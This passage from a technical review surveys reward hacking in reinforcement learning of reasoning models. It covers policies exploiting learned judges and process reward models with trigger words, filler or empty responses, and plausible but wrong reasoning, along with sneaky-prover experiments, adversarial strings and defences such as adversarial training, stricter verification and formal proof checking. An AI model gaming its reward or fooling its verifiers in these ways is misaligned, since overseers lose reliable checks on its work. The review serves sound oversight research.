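Training the reward model on more data postpones the peak, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{K, log M}, where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no gain and may start to do damage. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to that limit. The formula closely fitted their experiments,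 which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### The signal that random errors leave

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant. The policy generates a group of solutions to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes solutions with a positive result more likely.

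Suppose the judge only accepts (reward 1) or rejects (reward 0), and its errors depend on nothing except whether a solution is correct. It accepts a correct solution with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability FP, the false-positive rate. On average, a correct solution therefore earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − FP − FN.

If a share c of the group is correct, the average reward is c(1 − FN) + (1 − c)FP. After GRPO subtracts this average, correct solutions have (1 − c)J left on average and wrong ones have −cJ. With a perfect judge, these values would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors shrink both by the same factor, J, without changing their signs. For example, if a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.65. In a group where 40% of solutions are correct, the correct ones then average 0.39 above the group's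 average reward instead of 0.60, and the wrong ones average 0.26 below it instead of 0.40.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to describe how the share of wrong solutions, p, changes over training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, apart from the minus sign in front. The share of wrong solutions therefore shrinks if J is above 0, stays put if J is 0 and grows if J is below 0. As long as J is positive, a bad judge slows learning down but does not alter where it ends. Their experiments on programming tasks changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. By this standard even a very weak judge is good enough. Qwen2.5-72B, which rejected only 17% of a strong policy's wrong solutions, has a J of at most 0.17, and the equation would still predict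 progress.

Less encouragingly, the equation also implies that training changes nothing if p is 1, because the policy never writes a correct solution for training to reinforce.

Even for random errors, J does not fully determine the outcome of real training runs, which end before the equation reaches its limit. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' runs at J = 0.3 ended with scores of 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for exact rewards. In another study they review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of MATH problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Exact rewards raised it only to 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was 0.4, well above zero.

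Random errors do more damage in selection than in training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the same faulty answer checker in both, using a 1-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K. With an exact checker, best-of-32 selection raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 10% of the verdicts reversed, it raised accuracy to only 53.1%, keeping 57% of that gain. Two training runs at the same error rate kept 91% and 106% of the gain from training with exact rewards.

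When correct solutions are rare, most of the solutions a judge accepts can be wrong, so picking one of them often fails. For example, if one solution in 32 is right, a judge with 10% random errors also accepts about three wrong ones. Training instead uses many verdicts, about 20,000 in each of Hou's runs, so random errors largely cancel.

Reversed verdicts make the rewards more variable, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cancel the factor J exactly, contrary to Hou's argument. If 20% of solutions are correct, reversing 10% of verdicts cuts the gap in average reward between correct and wrong solutions from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.8. The optimiser can make up for the smaller gap by rescaling its updates, but it cannot make up for the extra noise.

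### When errors depend on the text

All of this assumes that a wrong solution's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on its content. That isn't true of the earlier judge that accepts anything with the right opening phrase. Suppose this judge also rejects 10% of correct solutions that lack the phrase, and that 20% of the policy's initial solutions are correct, none of which use the phrase.

| Kind of solution | Share | Chance of acceptance | Reward minus the average (0.22) |
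|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 90% | +0.68 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 4% | 100% | +0.78 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 76% | 0% | −0.22 |

The judge accepts 4 of every 80 wrong solutions, so its false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.85. Training favours the phrase even over correct work, although by the earlier reasoning it should go well. As wrong solutions with the phrase displace those without it, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.1. J depends on both the judge and the policy, so the value of 0.85 was accurate only for the policy before training.

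If the judge accepted the phrase only half the time, those solutions would start out 0.30 above the average, but correct ones would start 0.70 above it. Correct solutions would spread faster and soon raise the average above 0.5, after which training would discourage the phrase. The effect of a judge's error on training therefore depends on whether exploiting it earns more reward than honest work, not just on whether the judge makes it.

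The same arithmetic applies to gaps in reasoning. Suppose a judge never detects when a solution to a square-root equation doesn't check its candidate roots. If solutions score the same with or without the check, training won't discourage leaving it out. If the check makes a solution look hesitant and slightly lowers its score, training will remove the check.

Early measurements also mislead because strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

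### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these ideas on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These are easy to check exactly, so they could start with a perfect checker, add one kind of error to it, and track the true accuracy throughout. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. The table shows the results for their two main policies, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B.

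| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

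For the last two rows, Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for exact rewards.

The policies also changed the text around the rewarded word. With "Certainly", they added a polite opening and did the sum mostly as before. With "python", they wrote out a program, which they could not run, and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average amount by which solutions containing the trigger outscore the rest of their group under an exact checker. Across many three-token triggers, common ones led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a stall if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative advantage usually faded away before the policy could exploit them.

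A checker that initially accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce worse policies. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, training stalled. They then had it accept only those on one side, which removed about half of the accepted errors. The policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

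Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector.

Occasionally using an exact checker helped but did not remove the learned behaviour. Using it on one step in ten turned most stalls into delays, while preventing the "python" collapse required it on one step in two. Even then, the false-positive rate usually rose to 100%, as the policies learned to combine the trigger with correct work.

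These triggers are cruder than a missing case in a proof, and a policy encounters them in its first few samples. However, the main finding of Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies is that the pattern holds beyond planted errors. The harm from an error depended less on its rate than on whether the policy could find and reproduce it. In one study, programming tests wrongly accepted some faulty programs. This inflated training rewards but did not reduce accuracy on other problems, and the faulty acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. In another, a prompted judge tended to approve responses containing typical reasoning openers. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

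### Training against process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with two PRMs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, with a PRM's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%.

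To find out what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 examination without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that depended on style is therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores, so rewording alone probably does not explain the drop. The 43% of the gain lost in rephrasing is best read as the part that came from wording. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content, but accuracy was too low for better content to have meant many more right answers. Much of that 57% may also have had little to do with correctness.

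Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly. This greatly inflated the smaller Skywork PRM's scores for wrong reasoning, but not the Qwen PRM's. But ordinary training later fooled both.

The two runs show that a policy can win high scores from a PRM without solving problems. They are weaker evidence that training produces convincing wrong arguments, partly because the policy could hardly solve these problems to begin with. If it gets 3% of its attempts right, a group of eight contains no correct solution 78% of the time. A perfect judge would give every solution in such a group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from it. A PRM still scores some of the wrong solutions above others, so the policy mostly learns to produce the kinds of wrong solutions that the PRM scores highest. That is a realistic worry for problems at the limit of a policy's ability, but the runs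 don't show that a PRM would lead a policy away from correct solutions it can already find.

The other difficulty is that every response from the policy trained against the Qwen PRM became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM checks for wrong steps, and this sentence makes no claim that could be wrong. It also reaches no conclusion, so it is not a chain of reasoning that seems plausible at each step but is wrong overall, and a rule that requires a final answer for any reward would block it. The run against the Skywork PRM is more relevant because Tiwari and colleagues describe its outputs as elaborate but flawed reasoning.

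### Easier problems and better-informed judges

Similar failures occur on problems that the policy can solve, which largely answers the objection that Tiwari and colleagues' problems were too hard. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Before training, the smaller policy found at least one right answer to more than half of the MATH problems, so training had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. When they combined a PRM's step scores into a single reward for the whole solution, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat. According to Gupta and Joshi, the smaller policy's accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

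Giving the judge a reference solution did not prevent a collapse either. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, which used the reference solution to score the quality of each response's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. After that, the responses grew much longer and accuracy stopped improving. From step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum. By then the policy was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

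Tan and colleagues explain the crash as a feedback loop. Once a long, wrong response gets some credit, it may score above its group's average, and GRPO may then make similar responses more likely. The judge then has more of these responses to misjudge.

A PRM's training method can change which of its errors a policy learns to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a conventional PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. Against a PRM trained without human labels, the policy started exploiting errors much later. Against a third PRM, trained conventionally on labels from the unsupervised one, the policy no longer wrote empty responses. Instead, it wrote its entire solution as one long step, which makes scoring steps of little use because the policy decides what counts as a step.

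In most of these runs, the policy ended up producing responses that no human reader would mistake for a solution. We would expect this if training finds the easiest error first, since an empty response takes less skill than a subtle fallacy. Blocking the easy errors might push a policy towards subtle ones, but these runs did not last long enough under a good enough judge to show this.

The nearest evidence comes from creative writing, in a study that Gupta and Joshi review. Researchers trained policies against judges that reasoned before giving a score. The policies learned to write text that fooled both those judges and the separate judge the researchers used to measure true quality. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. For oversight, this is worse than empty responses because the check that should have exposed the problem approved the result.

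### Imperfect judges that helped

Some policies have improved when trained with learned judges of reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) studied solutions that jump to a right answer without justification, often because the policy seems to remember it. A judge scored each complete solution against criteria written for that problem, and the policy trained on those scores. This training reduced unjustified jumps by 71% and raised the share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Training on final answers alone did worse on all four sets of problems tested.

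The judge that caused Tan and colleagues' policy to collapse improved accuracy when it only ranked solutions that had already passed an exact check of the final answer. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 51.3% with this setup, compared with 46.3% for the exact check alone. Agrawal and colleagues likewise got better results when they used the PRM only for groups in which every answer was wrong. In both setups, the judge or PRM could not favor a wrong answer over a right one.

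Gupta and Joshi cite a rough threshold for prompted judges that compare answers with a reference. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the PRM results show that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail as a reward, so passing such a threshold doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve.

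Improved accuracy also doesn't prove that the judge taught the policy anything. In another study in the review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0 and should teach the policy nothing. Researchers still disagree about why accuracy rose, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the test problems. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, but 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

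## Making learned judges harder to fool

A learned judge can accept wrong reasoning because its training labels were wrong, its training data contained no errors of that kind, or it scores a step without working through it. These faults need different remedies, but every remedy can be judged by how much correct work the improved judge rejects and whether it still works against a policy trained to beat it. Researchers seldom test the second. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

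### Cleaner labels

Monte Carlo labels tend to miss mistakes that the policy recovers from, while a language model's labels tend to miss plausible ones. Zhang and colleagues had labelled the same solutions both ways, and they therefore kept only those for which both methods put the first error at the same step or neither found an error. This consensus filtering left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset located errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

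Suppose two methods each mislabel 30% of solutions independently, and two wrong labels always match. Both methods are right on 49% of solutions and wrong on 9%. The filter keeps these 58%, and the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to about 16%. The gain shrinks if the methods make the same mistakes. A plausible error that the policy often recovers from can pass both, and the PRM then learns that the step is correct. The filter also discards solutions on which the methods disagree, which probably include many of the subtle errors that would be most useful for training a PRM.

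Zhang and colleagues' released PRMs, trained on filtered labels, are much better at detecting bad reasoning in solutions with a right answer. The 7-billion-parameter version located the error in 56.0% of such solutions from Omni-MATH, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. It accepted 83.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, only about three percentage points less than the other PRM.

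But this same Qwen PRM gave full reward to a policy that answered every problem with one sentence promising to solve it. Consensus filtering corrects the labels on attempted solutions but doesn't help with responses unlike any in the training data.

### Training against a model that tries to fool the judge

A fixed collection of solutions contains only the errors some policy happened to make, so adversarial training adds errors aimed at the current judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school word problems that had known answers. A large GPT-4-family model, the "prover", wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scored them. The researchers prompted the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned reward for solutions the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong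 in the sneaky role.

Each round began with a fresh verifier, which learned from the solutions of the provers in all earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trained against it. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and that no prover can get to accept a wrong one (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier has both properties at an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game, but real models are not guaranteed to reach one.

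The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound apart from one flaw, such as an equation that mistranslated the problem. When GPT-4 scored short portions of these solutions, the average score rose over the rounds while the lowest score stayed very low. So a policy can learn to write reasoning that is almost entirely plausible and still wrong, at least when its developers reward it for being wrong. Ordinary training rewards a policy only for scoring high, and in the runs against PRMs the policies mostly learned cruder tricks.

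Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers, under three reward schemes, to attack the verifiers from each round. Most remedies have not been tested this way. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until a late round. A longer or different attack might still succeed. Unexpectedly, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

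The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check but less often correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get right answers. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds went on. They judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

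Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get right answers, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Their system scored 56.9% on school problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game scored 22.3%. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A faithful translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers, so the verifier still has to reject them.

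Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the idea to single steps. Their generator is trained to rewrite a correct step from a reference solution so that it is wrong. A PRM then judges the result, earning 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two models take turns training, and half of the PRM's examples are unaltered correct steps, which discourages it from rejecting everything.

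These rewards determine how subtle an error is worth attempting. Suppose a small edit leaves the step correct with probability c, and an incorrect step fools the PRM with probability f. The generator's average reward is then (1 − c)f − c. An obvious error that the PRM always catches gets a reward of 0, so a subtle edit is better only if f is above c/(1 − c). If the edit leaves the step correct 20% of the time, the incorrect steps must fool the PRM more than a quarter of the time.

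A program checks whether the altered step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. It may mark a valid step as wrong because the step uses a different method, or accept a wrong step that differs from the reference only by omitting a condition.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four language models on five sets of problems. They report that it raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average over the strongest earlier PRM, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The scores in their table give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points.

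They also trained a 12-billion-parameter policy with the PRM's scores as the reward. It reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with 83.0% when trained with the earlier PRM and 80.0% when rewarded for final answers. It is encouraging that the policy did not collapse, but it could already solve 76.8% of these problems, so it could often earn reward by solving them correctly.

The PRM still accepted solutions that applied theorems where their conditions failed, including one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect their generator rarely produced such errors. Adversarial training can only teach a judge about errors its opponent produces, and an opponent that rewrites one step at a time is unlikely to produce an argument that leaves out a case.

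A judge's resistance to deception also depends on how hard the opponent tries. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions in front of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6%), and 18 (9%) when the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was smaller and to keep up a convincing defence. Those rates are low, but Sonnet was only following a prompt. Reinforcement learning could have found and reinforced whatever worked in those 18 runs.

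Developers can keep correcting the judge while the policy trains. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested this with a search that repeatedly altered programs and kept the version a verifier scored highest. It reports that with a fixed learned verifier, the search stopped making progress within about 15 steps, and the programs' true score stayed at 0.178. When the verifier received corrections from real outcomes each round, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising after 250 steps. However, the corrected verifier also began to undervalue the good programs that the search was producing. With an exact verifier, the same search reached a true score of 0.869.

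Fixing a judge's known weaknesses leaves the unknown ones in place. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on short strings known to trick it. This prevented all eight collapses that such errors had caused in earlier training runs. Another search then found new strings that made the repaired judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

### Judges that reason before scoring

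*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM to write an analysis of each step before scoring it. The PRM reviews the earlier steps, examines the purpose of the current step and the source of its data, checks the calculation, and then answers "yes" or "no". The score is the average probability of "yes" over ten such analyses.

To get training examples, She and colleagues had a larger model analyze steps from PRM800K and kept the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. In a second stage, they trained the PRM to prefer analyses that reached the right verdict. The table compares R-PRM with two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, showing the percentage of first errors each one located and the percentage of sound solutions it accepted.

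| PRM | OlympiadBench errors | OlympiadBench sound | Omni-MATH errors | Omni-MATH sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, no analysis | 35.7 | 87.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| R-PRM, first stage | 48.6 | 77.3 | 40.1 | 75.5 |
| R-PRM, both stages | 60.2 | 67.8 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
| Filtered labels, no analysis | 55.7 | 85.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 |

R-PRM locates far more errors than the PRM trained directly on the human labels, but it rejects about a third of the sound solutions. The PRM trained on filtered labels finds nearly as many errors with much less computation and without generating any text, though it had several times as much training data. She et al. used R-PRM to choose among solutions and to guide a policy step by step, and neither use lets the policy learn the judge's weaknesses.

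A judge that writes out its analysis can still reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier were rewarded only for matching the experts' score, it could correctly give a flawed proof 0, cite a fault that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for matching the experts by the meta-verifier's assessment.

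The average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The same meta-verifier provided both the reward and the ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

Shao and colleagues then trained a policy to write proofs for this verifier. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

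0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment earns the most reward when it agrees with the verifier and describes real faults. If the verifier gives a flawed proof a score of 0, a policy that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing, while one that describes the flaw accurately can earn 0.24. This rewards honesty only about flaws that the verifier finds. If the verifier mistakenly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the policy can earn the full reward of 1 by calling the proof perfect, but only 0.76 by scoring it 0.

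As the policy improved, its new proofs became training data for the verifier. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got the label 1. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts. But a flaw that the verifier misses every time enters the training data as correct reasoning.

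For the hardest problems, they used the final model to both write and check proofs, revising them until one passed all 64 checks or the attempts ran out. If the checks are independent, a flaw that each check has a 10% chance of detecting has only about a 0.1% chance of escaping all 64, but a flaw the model cannot detect always escapes. Requiring all 64 passes can also reject many correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof has a 53% chance of passing them all, and if the error rate is 5%, the chance is below 4%.

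Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the system had fully solved 20 of 24 competition problems, including 11 of the 12 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This is the best evidence here that training against a learned judge can produce sound reasoning, not just reasoning that the judge scores highly. Retraining the verifier repeatedly probably helped. The grading does not show how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof when the policy cannot solve the problem, which is the situation that matters most for oversight.

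### Making every step show its support

Judges accept some flawed proofs because they fill gaps with their own arguments or don't check cited theorems. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a procedure meant to prevent both errors. An agent splits the proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full. For every step, it lists what comes from the proof, what comes from outside, and what is trivial background. Each outside result needs either a proof or a precise source, and the agent must check that the result's conditions hold. The agent may not replace the proof's argument with a different one.

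Each proof step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only when its support is complete. The agent can call a step "flawed" only after identifying a specific false statement, invalid inference or misapplied theorem and confirming the fault in a second look. The proof passes only if every step is verified. The agent rejects the proof after five consecutive rounds without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs from the First Proof challenge, all written by AI models and assessed by experts. The procedure rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The three wrongly rejected proofs relied on unstated conventions of their field. One assumed that a certain kind of group can be represented by matrices, which specialists would take for granted but the general definition doesn't guarantee.

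Twenty-one proofs are too few to establish much. A judge that misses a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. For valid proofs, accepting 8 of 11 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 39% to 94%. Sun repeated the test three times and got the same verdicts, which shows that the procedure is stable but adds no new proofs.

The comparison with simpler methods is also close. The same underlying model, reading the proofs one sentence at a time, caught 9 of the invalid proofs and accepted 9 of the valid ones, matching the procedure's total of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that it had already been exposed to the published First Proof material. The procedure has not been tested against a policy trained to satisfy it, which might learn to supply convincing but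 irrelevant sources.

### One objection, or a majority?

If a judge misses an error by chance, running it again should help, but taking a majority vote can lower the chance of catching the error. Suppose each check detects a particular flaw 30% of the time and wrongly flags a correct proof 2% of the time. With seven independent checks, a majority vote catches the flaw only 13% of the time, because at least four checks have to detect it. Rejecting the proof if any check flags it catches the flaw 92% of the time, but a correct proof then passes 87% of the time, compared with 98% for a single check.

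In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the single-objection rule. In their best version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, this raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. It also lowered the share of correct solutions the model accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%, whereas majority voting barely changed either share.

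Some solutions that seemed to have been rejected by mistake did contain errors. Huang and colleagues reread 20 that GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten had serious errors that the original human graders had missed, six had minor ones, and only four of the objections were baseless. For a smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so the rule suits strong judges much better than weak ones. The editing experiments used a similar rule, taking the lower of a PRM's score and a prompted judge's score.

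Using different judges instead of one judge repeatedly would help more if their mistakes were unrelated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for

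k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. Kohli found φ = 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items.

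These were not chains of reasoning, and "frontier" overstates a panel that included GPT-4o-mini. The "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. However, Kohli found that such difficult items explained little of the gap. A second task, choosing the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0.

Newer and more accurate judges are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. Suppose two judges each make errors on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. With a correlation of 0.56 the figure is

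0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8%. The second judge therefore catches only about 40% of the first one's errors.

Adding weaker models to a panel made the judges' errors more independent but didn't always improve the verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three frontier judges alone. They caution that this equivalent number of judges does not predict a majority's accuracy.

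Gupta and Joshi found no test of combined judges in reinforcement learning. A panel makes it harder for a policy to exploit one judge's peculiarity. But wrong reasoning that fools every judge would still earn full reward, and training would reinforce it.

### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the problem of judgement because it rejects any proof with a gap, however well written. The earlier solution missed the endpoint x = 3 and gave 0 as the largest value of x² − 2x for x between 0 and 3. A formal version would have to prove that x² − 2x ≤ 0 throughout that range, which is impossible because the value at x = 3 is 3.

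The weak point, as with OpenAI's manuscripts, is that the formal statement may not match the original question. Suppose a policy wrongly claims that the largest value of x² − 2x for x from 0 to 3 is 10, and someone translates this as "x² − 2x ≤ 10 for every x from 0 to 3". Lean will accept a proof of that statement because it is true, but the translation omits the requirement that x² − 2x equals 10 for some x in the range. Contradictory assumptions are even worse. If a statement assumes that a number is both above 3 and below 2, no such number exists, so anything can be proved about it.

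Such faults occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof. Some statements were empty in this way, and others were impossible to prove. In another study they cite, a system automatically translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Lean's guarantee does not cover the remaining errors if they arose in translation.

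Formal checking also rejects correct work that nobody has formalised. A rule that accepted only results with complete Lean proofs would have held back more than half of the results in OpenAI's October release, whether or not they were correct. Sun points out that Lean depends on libraries of definitions and theorems that people must build and maintain, and that these are often missing at the frontier of research.

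A proof checker, however, has an advantage over any learned judge when a policy is trained to beat it. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that a sound checker's rate of false acceptances does not depend on how the policy found the proof, so more optimisation can only produce more valid proofs of the given statement. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but in the program search in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, optimising against an exact verifier also improved real performance. Gupta and Joshi also cite a training method that rewarded a policy's most common answer only if a Lean proof supported it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, nearly the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained with the true answers.

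The advantage disappears if the policy chooses the statement as well as the proof, since it can then earn reward by proving something easier. Someone has to choose the formal statement beforehand and check that it matches the question. This is far less work than checking a long proof, but it may still require an expert when the statement rests on many new definitions.

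## The case for supervising reasoning steps, premise by premise

Some plans for safe AI use learned judges for more than picking answers to mathematics problems. Process supervision rewards a model for the steps of its reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards it for results. Advocates of process supervision consider it safer as well as more accurate, and their argument depends on how well learned judges can evaluate reasoning.

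### The argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, explain why their organisation, Ought, committed itself to process supervision. They describe a spectrum of machine learning systems, from those trained as a whole on their final results to those broken into parts that people understand and supervise directly. People already trust some work because they understand its parts. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not seen a similar telescope succeed.

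Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, many important tasks, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over decades or doing theoretical research, don't produce results in time for a model to learn from them. Second, even when results are available, measures of them can make things seem good when they are not. They expect that sufficiently capable systems trained on such measures will eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if that is the easiest way to score well.

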